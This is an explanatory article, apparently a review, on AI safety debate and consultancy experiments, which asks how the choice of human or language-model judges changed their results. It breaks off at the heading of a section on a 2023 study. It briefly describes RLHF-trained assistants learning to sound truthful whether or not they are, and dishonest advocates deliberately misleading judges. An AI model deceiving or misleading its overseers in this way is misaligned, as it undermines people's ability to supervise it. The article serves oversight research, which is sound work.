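# How the choice of judges changed the results of AI debate and consultancy experiments

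## How debate and consultancy experiments work

Debate and consultancy are procedures for getting a true answer from an expert whom the questioner cannot fully trust. In debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. In consultancy, a single advocate argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. AI safety researchers use both to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their experiments have used judges ranging from online workers paid by the task to competitive debaters to language models, and have given conflicting results.

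### Why the judge knows less

Developers commonly train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the assistant towards outputs that the second model rates highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, training teaches the assistant to sound truthful whether or not it is. The search for methods that still work in that situation is called "scalable oversight". To test a method, researchers need judges who can't find the answer alone, and questions whose answers the researchers already know, so that they can mark the judges right or wrong.

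*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to judge answers that a person can't reliably assess alone. People can demonstrate the easiest tasks, and they can assess some harder tasks that they can't perform, such as a robot's backflip. In the hardest tasks, the answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so a second system has to point it out. That criticism may also be flawed and need criticism in turn. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange until they reach a statement simple enough for the judge to assess. Debate is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

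"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears the full case for either place, only a single line of argument from a very large tree of possible arguments. If both sides choose their arguments well, the end of that line is evidence about the whole tree.

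Irving and colleagues made the idea precise by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm H that returns yes or no:

- The judge alone computes H(q) for a question q.
- With one adviser, the judge can confirm any answer for which some checkable piece of evidence x exists, written ∃x H(q, x).
- With an opponent who may reply y to whatever the first side says, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): the first side wins only if it has a statement that survives every reply.

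If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose Alice lies about how many primes there are below some enormous number. If she then gives counts for the two halves of the range that add up to her total, at least one must be wrong. Bob says which half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

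However, the honest side has to be able to work out those counts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the original scheme assumes an honest debater who can carry out an exponential number of computing steps, and they design protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

Theorems of this kind assume that the judge never makes a mistake. With human judges, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists two open questions about the claim: whether it holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion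 and deception.

### One question, argued both ways

In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, so that exactly one side is right. Michael and colleagues used people in every role in part of their study, and they published a debate and a consultancy on the same question about a science-fiction story called "The Cool War". The question is why Pashkov, a Soviet spy, sold small arms to the Cubans. The correct answer, A, is that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The advocates could read the story, but the judge could not.

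The debate went as follows.

1. The judge read the question and recorded a prior belief, which was 50% for each answer.
2. Both debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. Each had 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotations from the story. The software highlighted these so that the judge knew they were genuine. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that "we favor any disturbance close to the United States". Debater A quoted a report that the arrested Cubans blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them.
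3. The judge moved to 70% for B, put questions to both sides and asked for another round.
4. The debaters answered in turn. The judge moved to 60% for A and asked how exactly Pashkov had framed the Cubans.
5. Debater A quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, lifted from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and added that B's conversation came earlier in the story. Debater B used the turn to quote more of the arms sale.
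6. The judge noticed that B had not contested any of this, and ended the debate at 99% for A.

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the penalty for continuing, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, one who gives 99% to the right answer scores about −0.01, and one who gives 99% to the wrong answer scores about −6.6. The rule rewards judges for reporting what they believe. The penalty discourages them from prolonging the session until they have read most of the story through quotations.

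In the consultancy, one person argued for B, the wrong answer. The consultant had 1,500 characters per turn and 500 characters of quotations, twice a debater's allowance, so a round contained as much material as a debate round. The judge again began at 50%. The consultant used the "disturbance" line repeatedly. When the judge asked what a dishonest advocate would cite in favour of A, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans had been caught with weapons but called the case for A a "tough sell". Neither mentioned the stolen car. After eleven turns from the consultant, the judge wrongly favoured B at 60%, remarking that some evidence might still be hidden.

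Michael and colleagues picked this pair because the debate succeeded where the consultancy failed, so it is not evidence for either protocol, but it does show how the two work differently. In the debate, someone who had read the story had a reason to bring up the invoice, whereas in the consultancy the judge would have had to guess that something like it existed.

### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

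If consultants always argued for the correct answer, a judge could score perfectly by agreeing with them. Assigning the answer at random removes that shortcut. It also gives the judge the same starting point as in a debate, where either side is equally likely to be right. The accuracy of a consultancy is then the average of two cases:

accuracy = ½ (accuracy when the consultant is right + accuracy when the consultant is wrong)

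If a judge always believes the consultant, the judge's accuracy is 100% when the consultant argues for the correct answer and 0% when the consultant argues for the wrong one. The average is 50%, which is no better than guessing at random.

The other reason is that consultancy resembles RLHF, in which a single person also deals with a single system that may be unreliable, and nobody argues the other side. An assistant that has learned to please its raters may mislead them some of the time. A consultant with the wrong answer misleads the judge on purpose and as well as it can, which is why Michael and colleagues call consultancy a worst-case variant of RLHF. They add that a real assistant may well be right more than half the time. Consultancy results are therefore a poor guide to how people fare with an ordinary assistant, but they are useful for comparison with debate, which has the same kind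 of advocate and judge but adds an opponent.

### The reading questions

Most of these experiments take their questions from QuALITY, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test whether language models could understand long documents. Its passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and most are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. The team hired 22 writers, many with degrees or teaching experience in literature, to read the passages and write questions with four answer options.

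Two groups of readers then tested every question. The first group, three or five readers per question, read the whole passage without a time limit. They answered the question, said whether it was clear, and picked the most tempting wrong option, called the "best distractor". The second group, always five readers, saw the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to answer after it disappeared. If most of these hurried readers got a question wrong but careful readers could answer it, the question went into the hard subset, which holds 3,360 of the dataset's 6,737 questions.

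Multiple-choice questions about stories suit debate experiments because the text establishes the correct answer, but a quick search tends not to find it. The stories are fictional and mostly obscure, so a judge is unlikely to know the answer beforehand. Experimenters cut the four options to two, the correct answer and a strong distractor, so that the dishonest side has something plausible to argue. They also filter the questions; Michael and colleagues, for instance, kept only hard ones that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context.

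### Two ways of keeping the judge ignorant

One way is to hide the story from the judge altogether, as in the example above. Under this information asymmetry, the advocates can read the source text and the judge sees only the parts they choose to quote. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as advocates and had software check each quotation against the story, marking it as verified or unverified. Without such a check, they note, the dishonest side could invent a different story and the judge could not find out. Irving and colleagues had similarly pointed out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever shows the coin.

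The other way is to let the judge see the story, but too briefly to read it in full. Bowman (2022), in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, describes reading time as a stand-in for expertise. One of these texts takes around 20 minutes to read, and the aim was to get reliable answers from people who read for less time than that. The first such experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave judges 90 seconds with the passage, one written argument for each answer, and short extracts that linked to their place in the text. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgment.

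A judge with 90 seconds and a search box can ignore the advocates and look for the answer directly, while a judge who cannot see the story has to work from what the advocates supply. Michael and colleagues therefore regard accuracy figures from the two designs as not comparable. In both designs, the judge lacks only the text, and might reason about it as well as the advocates if given it. Khan and colleagues distinguish this from capability asymmetry, in which the advocates are more able than the judge.

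### What the experiments measure

The main measure is judge accuracy, the share of judgments that pick the correct answer. With two options, guessing would be right 50% of the time on average. The debate-consultancy gap is judge accuracy under debate minus judge accuracy under consultancy, in percentage points. The two experiments by Parrish and colleagues included no consultancy, so they have no such gap. They compared judges who saw arguments with judges who saw only the passage and extracts, or, in the first experiment, the passage alone.

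In experiments that hide the text from the judge, the lower reference point is the naive baseline, which is the accuracy of a judge who sees only the question and the two options. A score above 50% on this baseline is due to luck, clues in the wording or, if the judge is a language model, the story having been in its training data.

The upper reference point is the accuracy of people who can read the whole text. Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each question in a sample and took the majority vote, which was correct for 89.1% of questions in the hard subset. Those readers chose among four options, whereas a debate judge usually decides alone between two. Khan and colleagues treat 89% as a lower bound for readers of their own questions, because they kept only questions that every original untimed reader answered correctly. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters after each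 debate whether the official answer was correct. Counting arguable cases as half right, they estimated a ceiling of about 92.5%.

Protocols also differ in how much the judge takes part. In an interactive protocol, the judge comments or asks questions between rounds, while in a static one, the judge reads a finished transcript and then decides. Static consultancy still needs someone to question the consultant, and Khan and colleagues used a language model for this.

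Many studies ask judges for an answer and how confident they are in it, so that researchers can check whether the judges are well calibrated. A well-calibrated judge is right 70% of the time when 70% confident. Calibration matters most where a wrong answer would do serious harm, because a judge whose doubts are reliable can abstain when unsure.

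## Three explanations for the conflicting results

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found in two experiments that debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. Starting in 2023, Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found that debate did help, using questions from the same dataset.

The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the 2022 experiments didn't include consultancy. Debate might add nothing to a good set of extracts and still be better than a lone consultant. But it is still odd that debate looked useless in one setting and useful in the other. One explanation is that only careful, practised judges can benefit from a debate. Another is that debate could do little to help with the task used in the early experiments. A third is that judges affect how accurate a protocol is, but not which protocol does best.

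### Careful judges

The most detailed argument that judge skill explains the conflicting results comes from a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, where habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, posted a link to the 2023 study.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy twice, once with human advocates and once with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They found a significant difference only with the humans, where judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy (p = 0.04). If the protocols were equally good, a difference this large would turn up about one time in 25. The discussion began with a critic who wrote that the result "sure does sound like nothingsauce", and that even someone with no great hopes for debate would have expected a bigger effect. The critic also suspected the researchers of making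 a poor result look better, as academics have every incentive to do. Another commenter pointed out that some of the same people had already reported in the titles of two papers that debate did not help.

One of the authors replied that the team had from the start expected a clear difference only in the human comparison, though they had not corrected for testing several comparisons. Each human debate took about two person-hours, which kept the sample small. The knowledge gap between advocates and judges was also small, since the advocates' only advantage was access to a story that takes about half an hour to read. This author expected debate to help more as that gap grew.

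A second author focused on the judges. The author and a colleague had judged 36 of the human debates between them and got every one right. Most of the other judges' mistakes in debates looked avoidable, and the author guessed that "more careful judges overall could increase debate accuracy to at least 90%". Beyond that, flaws in the questions would start to limit accuracy. The mistakes in consultancies did not look avoidable in the same way.

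Judges of debates often went wrong because they stopped after one round or missed a clear argument from the honest side, and a more patient judge would avoid both mistakes. Patience helps less in consultancy, where a dishonest consultant can hide evidence. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The two perfect judges had helped to run the study, and picking out top scorers afterwards selects partly for luck. The author who defended the main result also called consultancy a reasonably strong baseline when the judge is skilled and persistent, since such a judge can keep asking for evidence until satisfied. If so, skill helps in consultancy too. Parrish and colleagues kept only the better half of their trial judges for their two-turn experiment and still found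 no benefit from the arguments.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes more exactly what a good judge does. One language model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. In the other two, the judges did much less checking of their own when there was a critic. In one of these pairings, judges had done their own checking in 67–82% of their correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. They summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. However, the critics in these two pairings were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so even a diligent judge would have gained little from them. Five pairings are too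 few to separate the effect of the judges' reduced checking from that of the critics' limited ability.

### A stable ranking

Khan and colleagues ran debate and consultancy with people and with language models as judges. They found that both kinds of judge were more accurate under debate, and concluded that the protocol "is robust to variation in judge skill". That claim covers debate's lead over consultancy but not the judges' accuracy, which varied. People reached 88% under debate and 78% under consultancy, while GPT-4-Turbo reached 76% and 54%.

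Debate could plausibly help any judge more than consultancy does, because a debater has an opponent ready to expose a misleading quotation and a consultant does not. Khan and colleagues also held a tournament between AI debaters and had three different language models judge it. With all three judges, debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer.

A stable ranking would let researchers compare protocols using cheap judges, such as language models, and expect the same winner with human experts. But the ranking may hold only for judges above some minimum level of ability. In a later online discussion, one of the study's researchers wrote that debate clearly beat the baselines when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, helped only slightly with Anthropic's Claude 2.1, and showed no clear benefit with the weaker GPT-3.5.

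A stable ranking also does not explain the 2022 results, when debate was the only protocol. But it would rule out the possibility that debate beat consultancy in 2023 only because of the particular judges.

### A different task

Michael and colleagues attribute the earlier null results to three differences in design, none of which involved the choice of judges.

One explanation is the length of the debates. The 2022 debates ended after one or two turns, whereas in 2023 the judge could always ask for another round. Under that rule, a debater who lies has to expect a reply and may have to defend the lie for as long as the judge remains unconvinced. Michael and colleagues suggest that this leads debaters to lie less and gives the judge more reason to trust a claim that has gone unrefuted. Parrish and colleagues had a similar idea after their first experiment, in which the two arguments were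 written independently and neither addressed the other's weaknesses. They then added counter-arguments, but accuracy did not improve.

Later experiments with language models give little support to the length explanation. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and found no measurable change, because nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Both experiments fixed the number of rounds in advance, so they did not test whether debaters argue more honestly when they don't know which round will be the last.

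Michael and colleagues also let the judge question the debaters, who could then spend their words on what the judge needed to know. Khan and colleagues tested the effect of this interaction and found identical accuracy whether human judges questioned the AI debaters or only read a finished transcript, a result they called surprising. Interaction is also an odd explanation for debate's lead over consultancy. Michael and colleagues say that it strengthens consultancy as a baseline, because questioning is the judge's only defence against a dishonest consultant.

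The remaining difference is the size of the knowledge gap, which was wider in 2023 because the judges could not see the story. The 2022 judges may have learned more from skimming it than from two short arguments, and so given the arguments little attention. A survey from the first 2022 experiment fits this account. Workers who said they read the extracts, which led them back to the story, were more accurate than those who did not, while Parrish and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between workers who said they read the arguments and workers who said they ignored them.

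This is the best supported of the three differences, and other researchers have taken it up. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on these questions weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than from testing claims. That benefit would be real but narrower than the one promised in the original proposal.

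A knowledge gap can also exist without a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had an AI model debate little-known scientific and technological developments in front of members of the public. The debaters had no private source to quote from, but judges' accuracy still rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. It did not rise with a consultant. These judges knew much less about the subjects than the debaters did, so the result is compatible with the knowledge-gap explanation if that explanation includes gaps that don't depend on a hidden text.

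Michael and colleagues changed the length, the interaction and the knowledge gap together, and also replaced the crowdworker and freelance judges with mostly experienced debaters. Their results therefore can't show which change mattered, or whether the new judges alone would have been enough.

### Level, gap and ranking

"The judges changed the result" can mean several things. New judges may be more or less accurate by the same amount under both protocols, which changes overall accuracy but not the gap between debate and consultancy. They may gain more under one protocol than the other, which widens or narrows the gap. Or they may do better under consultancy than under debate, which reverses the ranking. The figures below are invented to illustrate these cases.

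| Judges (invented figures) | Debate | Consultancy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judges | 75% | 65% | +10 points |
| New judges: level rises | 85% | 75% | +10 points |
| New judges: gap widens | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| New judges: gap narrows | 78% | 75% | +3 points |
| New judges: ranking reverses | 70% | 75% | −5 points |

If judge skill explains the conflict, debate's accuracy advantage over consultancy should be small or absent with careless judges and larger with better ones, because care prevents more mistakes in debates than in consultancies. Higher scores from better judges wouldn't be enough to confirm this explanation, since they would also occur if skill helped equally under both protocols.

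If the ranking is stable, changing the judges can change the level and the gap by any amount, as long as debate stays ahead of consultancy. This is a weak prediction, and four of the five rows in the table fit it.

If differences between the tasks explain the conflicting results, then using new judges on the same task should change their overall accuracy but leave the gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy roughly the same. That gap should change when the same judges switch from a story they can skim to one they cannot see.

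The choice of judges can change the size of the gap between debate and consultancy without changing which one does better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), members of the public judged claims about COVID-19 after a debate or a consultancy. Overall, they were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy, a lead of about 10 points. The lead was 15.2 points among judges who had started out with mainstream views, and debate was ahead in every group.

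In Carro and colleagues' experiment, human judges scored about 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy. When Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judged the same topics without any instruction about what to believe, it scored about 2 points higher after debate, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The model had been right about 85% of the time before it read any arguments, and its accuracy fell under both protocols. So the gap may have shrunk more because of how much the model already knew than because of its skill as a judge.

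The figures from Khan and colleagues don't fit the judge-skill explanation well. People were better judges than GPT-4-Turbo, yet their accuracy was only 10 points higher under debate than under consultancy, while the model's was 22 points higher. This may partly reflect a limit of the measure. The human judges scored 88% under debate, close to the estimated ceiling for these questions, and 78% under consultancy, which left them room to improve. A judge who guesses would have no gap between the two protocols. The gap will therefore tend to be largest for judges of middling ability, even if skill helps equally in both protocols. This makes a narrow gap among excellent judges weak evidence that debate has stopped helping them.

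## Crowdworkers and screened freelancers in the 2022 experiments

If debate needs careful judges, its results should improve when researchers use better judges for the same task. The two experiments from 2022 come close to testing this. In both, judges had limited time with a story from QuALITY and chose between two answers, and the second experiment reused the arguments from the first. For the first, the researchers recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For the second, they hired freelancers, accepting one in nine applicants.

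### Mechanical Turk workers with 90 seconds

For the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers as advocates through Upwork, a freelancing website. The writers read each story in full. For each question, they argued for one of the two answers in at most 500 characters and picked one to three extracts to support it. Each time a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned $0.10 if it was correct and $0.50 if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

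Mechanical Turk workers could try out as judges if they had completed at least 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of 98%. The qualifying test had five passages of 105 to 184 words, with two multiple-choice questions on each. Of the 400 workers who took it, 249 passed by scoring at least 90%, and 194 of those went on to judge. The test included no long texts or misleading arguments.

Judges earned $0.15 per question and $0.40 more for a correct answer, so guessing paid badly. A judge who was right 65% of the time and spent 90 seconds on each question would earn $16.40 an hour. Three judges answered each question, and each found out immediately whether they were right.

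About one question in ten was a catch trial, an easy question that checked whether judges were paying attention. In the conditions with extracts or arguments, the researchers made catch trials by pairing the wrong answer with plainly irrelevant material from another question. Workers who scored below 60% on these after at least five attempts could not continue. Only 6.2% of workers were removed this way, and the median score was 88.9%, so most judges were making an effort. But the catch trials only tested whether judges could notice that an argument was irrelevant, which is much easier than noticing that a relevant argument is misleading.

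The judges rotated through three conditions: the passage alone, the passage with both writers' extracts, and the passage with both the extracts and the arguments. No judge saw the same question twice. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy only by how they had selected the wrong answer to each question. They chose wrong answers that had fooled at least three of QuALITY's five hurried readers or that most of its careful readers had called the best distractor. About half of the wrong answers met both criteria.

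| Wrong answer had tempted | Passage only | With extracts | With extracts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups of readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

About half the questions belong in the first row, so overall accuracy must have been between 65% and 69% with the passage alone, about 73% with extracts, and 70% or 71% with both extracts and arguments. Adding the arguments appears to have lowered accuracy by two or three percentage points, but the researchers concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect.

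The middle column is a demanding baseline. Its extracts came from two writers arguing for opposite answers, so the judges already had the evidence that each side thought most useful. The arguments added the writers' explanation of that evidence. Together, the extracts and arguments raised accuracy by one to five points over the passage alone, depending on the row, and this small gain came from the extracts.

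The judges don't seem to have spent long on the arguments. They took a median of 69 seconds with the passage alone, 54 seconds with extracts, and 57 seconds when they had arguments too. Two arguments of 500 characters each take around 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so many judges probably skimmed them or looked less at the story. Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate, which is some evidence that spending more time would not have helped, though they had at most 90 seconds.

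Superficial features of the arguments influenced judges somewhat. Judges became about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every 10 extra words in its argument, and 4.2 points more likely for each extra extract. Arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so a preference for length could only add noise.

Many judges also distrusted what they read. In a survey of 91 workers, 51 said they had used the arguments. Another 21, nearly a quarter, said they had ignored them from the start or had given up on them after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave other answers. Ignoring the arguments is sensible for someone who knows that one of every two is false, and Parrish and colleagues call it an unintended consequence of their design. But it can't explain the null result, because if a quarter of judges had ignored the arguments and the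 rest had gained four points from them, average accuracy would still have risen by three points.

Some workers were consistently better than others, but their skill carried over unevenly between conditions. Accuracy with the passage alone predicted accuracy with arguments moderately well (a correlation of 0.43). Accuracy with extracts predicted it poorly (0.15), even though the extracts condition was more similar to the arguments condition. Perhaps the workers who did well with arguments were mainly good at searching a story. These correlations are rough, though, because some workers had answered as few as ten questions in a condition.

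### A second pool in the same experiment

A smaller group of Mechanical Turk workers judged the arguments while the writers were still producing them, so that the researchers could give feedback and work out bonuses. These pilot judges had passed a harder test than the main group. They first read a 3,500-word passage and answered 15 questions about it, and 77 of 140 workers passed the 85% threshold. They then did a timed trial run of the judging task with extra catch trials. To qualify, a worker had to beat chance in at least two of the three conditions and miss no more than one catch trial. Fifty-seven workers qualified, or 41% of those who had taken the first test, compared with 62% for the main pool.

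The published results don't allow much of a comparison between the two pools of judges, although the pools differed in quality and judged the same kind of material on the same platform. Parrish and colleagues reported the pilot results separately, in a chart of how many judges got each question right, without accuracy figures. Five judges answered each question in the pilot but only three did in the main experiment, so the charts would differ even if the judges were equally good. If each judge independently had a 72% chance of being right on every question, all three would be right 37% of the time, but all five only 19% of the time. The time limits also differed, with pilot judges getting 60, 90 or 120 seconds depending on the round.

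Some judges in the pilot had complained that 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments, so the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds and later to 120 for some questions. Accuracy hardly changed, and was if anything slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. Most of the small improvement came when judges saw the passage without any arguments. Slightly more time therefore did not make the arguments useful, even to judges who had passed a stricter test.

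Bowman, who worked on both experiments, still thought that part of the problem was that the judges had not been careful enough. In an online discussion of the first result, Bowman wrote that single-turn debate would have to rely on "an extremely careful judge", and that the time limit had prevented the judges from being that careful. Paul Christiano, who helped first propose debate, replied that debates with more turns could probably handle these questions, though the debates might have to become quite complicated. The next experiment gave the judges more time and added a second turn.

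### Sixteen freelancers out of 144 applicants

Parrish and colleagues advertised the second judging job on Upwork, asking for people with strong written English. Applicants described their experience with reading comprehension questions and wrote two short pieces, one about whether logic or evidence is more helpful in assessing an argument and the other a persuasive story about their favourite fruit. The researchers rated 56 of the 144 applicants as "strong hires", meaning that their writing was thoughtful, nearly free of errors and supported by evidence or examples. They hired 32 of these, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors.

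The 32 then took part in a pilot. They first judged questions without seeing the story and without a time limit, once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. They could then look at the story for up to five minutes before a third judgment. For comparison, some saw only the extracts at each stage. The researchers kept the 16 who did best on the third judgment, though some of these will have done well partly by luck.

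The selection was based on the third judgment, and by then the judges had the story in front of them. Someone who weighed the arguments badly but found things in a text quickly could still score well. The selection therefore favoured good readers and searchers, who may need less help from an advocate.

The researchers also used the pilot to set a time limit of five minutes per judgment for the main experiment. The better judges in the pilot had spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening arguments, 56 on the counter-arguments and 117 on the story. Five minutes was enough for all but the slowest judges to read the opening arguments and then consult the story.

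Professional writers, again hired through Upwork, wrote the counter-arguments. One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its master, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them. The argument for the wrong answer was that captors who want their captives unharmed are probably bounty hunters. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

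The researchers rated a sample of the material from 1 to 10, and all four kinds of argument averaged above 7. They judged that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut. Poor writing therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

### Paying judges to admit doubt

Judges in the second experiment answered on a seven-point slider. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three positions on either side showed increasing confidence in one answer. Their bonuses depended on the slider's position, and the researchers changed the bonuses partway through because judges were more confident than expected. In a survey after the pilot, several judges had said they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive or thought they were supposed to choose.

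Under the first scheme, which Parrish and colleagues call "simple", abstaining earned $0.15. The weakest commitment to an answer earned $0.30 if it was right and cost $0.05 if it was wrong. For a judge who is right with probability p, committing pays better than abstaining when

0.30p − 0.05(1 − p) > 0.15,

that is, when p is above about 57%. Under the second scheme, "encourage abstain", abstaining earned $0.20, while the weakest commitment earned $0.35 or cost $0.17, which raises the break-even point to about 71%. The researchers describe the two thresholds as 60% and 75%. Along with the new bonuses, they told the judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong and that nobody would lose the job for doing it often.

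The judges answered each question twice, first after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, they saw the passage and the writers' extracts at both stages but none of the arguments. The last column of the table gives the percentage of judgments that were correct, excluding abstentions.

| Judgment and bonus scheme | Arguments shown | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct, without abstentions |
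|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, simple | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| First, simple | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Second, simple | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Second, simple | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| First, encourage abstain | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| First, encourage abstain | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Second, encourage abstain | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
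| Second, encourage abstain | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Under the simple scheme, judges with arguments were about three points less accurate than judges without them. Under the stricter scheme, the difference disappears if abstentions are left out, but judges with arguments abstained more often. If half of all abstentions are counted as correct, judges with arguments were still about one point less accurate.

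The counter-arguments seem to have made little difference. Under the stricter scheme, the share of correct answers rose by 4.1 points between the first and second judgments, but it also rose by 3.4 points for judges who saw no arguments. Most of the rise came from judging the question a second time, perhaps with a few more extracts.

Parrish and colleagues tested these differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, a method for checking whether a change in conditions shifts the same people's results by more than they ordinarily vary. The factors were whether judges saw arguments, whether the judgment was the first or second, and which bonus scheme applied. With abstentions removed, no factor or combination of factors had a significant effect on accuracy. On the full seven-point scale, only the bonus scheme had a significant effect (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01).

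The 12 in that result is one less than the number of people analyzed, so the result seems to rest on 13 of the 16 judges. With so few judges, the test could easily miss a real difference of three points in either direction, so the experiment doesn't establish that arguments do harm. It is better evidence against a large benefit, because if arguments truly raised accuracy by ten points, the observed three-point loss would have to be due to chance.

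Judges who saw arguments were slightly less accurate. Under the simple scheme, they were also more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. Under the stricter scheme, they were slightly less likely to be confident either way. This pattern is worrying for anyone who hopes judges will recognize when a debate has failed to settle a question, although paying them to abstain removed most of it.

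### Better judges, same result

The two experiments are most comparable at the freelancers' first judgment under the simple scheme. At that point the freelancers had seen only the opening arguments, as the Mechanical Turk workers had, so the number of turns was effectively the same.

The freelancers were more accurate. With extracts alone, they scored 81% if abstentions are left out, or 79% if each abstention counts as a coin toss, against about 73% for the Mechanical Turk workers. With arguments, they scored 78% or 76%, against 70% or 71%. The freelancers' lead was between five and eight points in both conditions, but the arguments still lowered each group's accuracy by two or three points.

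If the careful-judge explanation were right and the Mechanical Turk workers had failed to benefit because they were careless, the freelancers, who were more capable and had over three times as long, should have benefited at least a little from the same arguments. The freelancers also had room to improve, since the untimed readers tested by Pang and colleagues got 93.5% of all QuALITY questions right, and only a slightly lower share of the hard ones.

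However, the freelancers also worked under different conditions. They had five minutes instead of 90 seconds, could abstain, and were offered different bonuses. The extra time could have made the arguments more useful, because judges could read them properly, or less useful, because judges could check the story for themselves. In the alien ship example, a judge could search the text for "bounty" and find nothing, without an advocate's help. Judges chosen for their ability to weigh arguments, and given no access to the story, might have behaved differently.

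Some of the questions may also have been too ambiguous for any judge to settle. Parrish and colleagues noticed that many had one plainly false answer, but that others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers could be defended. One question from the first experiment asked what showed the humility of a space pilot called Si. The correct answer was that he didn't expect to be treated as a celebrity in a fashionable bar, and the wrong one was his behaviour at a banquet held to present him with a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer could truthfully say that Si cared little for gold watches and wanted only enough money to live on.

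In the discussion of Bowman's post, Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debates about short stories, described a similar difficulty: people arguing about what a text implies often don't know why they read it as they do, so they can't explain their reasons to a judge. Barnes guessed that the bigger problem in this case was how short the debates were. After the second experiment, Bowman was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not for this task with so little time and discussion.

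Neither experiment included consultancy, so the results are not direct evidence of whether debate works better. The judges who saw no arguments still had extracts chosen by both sides, whereas a consultant would have given them evidence for only one answer.

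## Experienced debaters as judges in the 2023 New York University study

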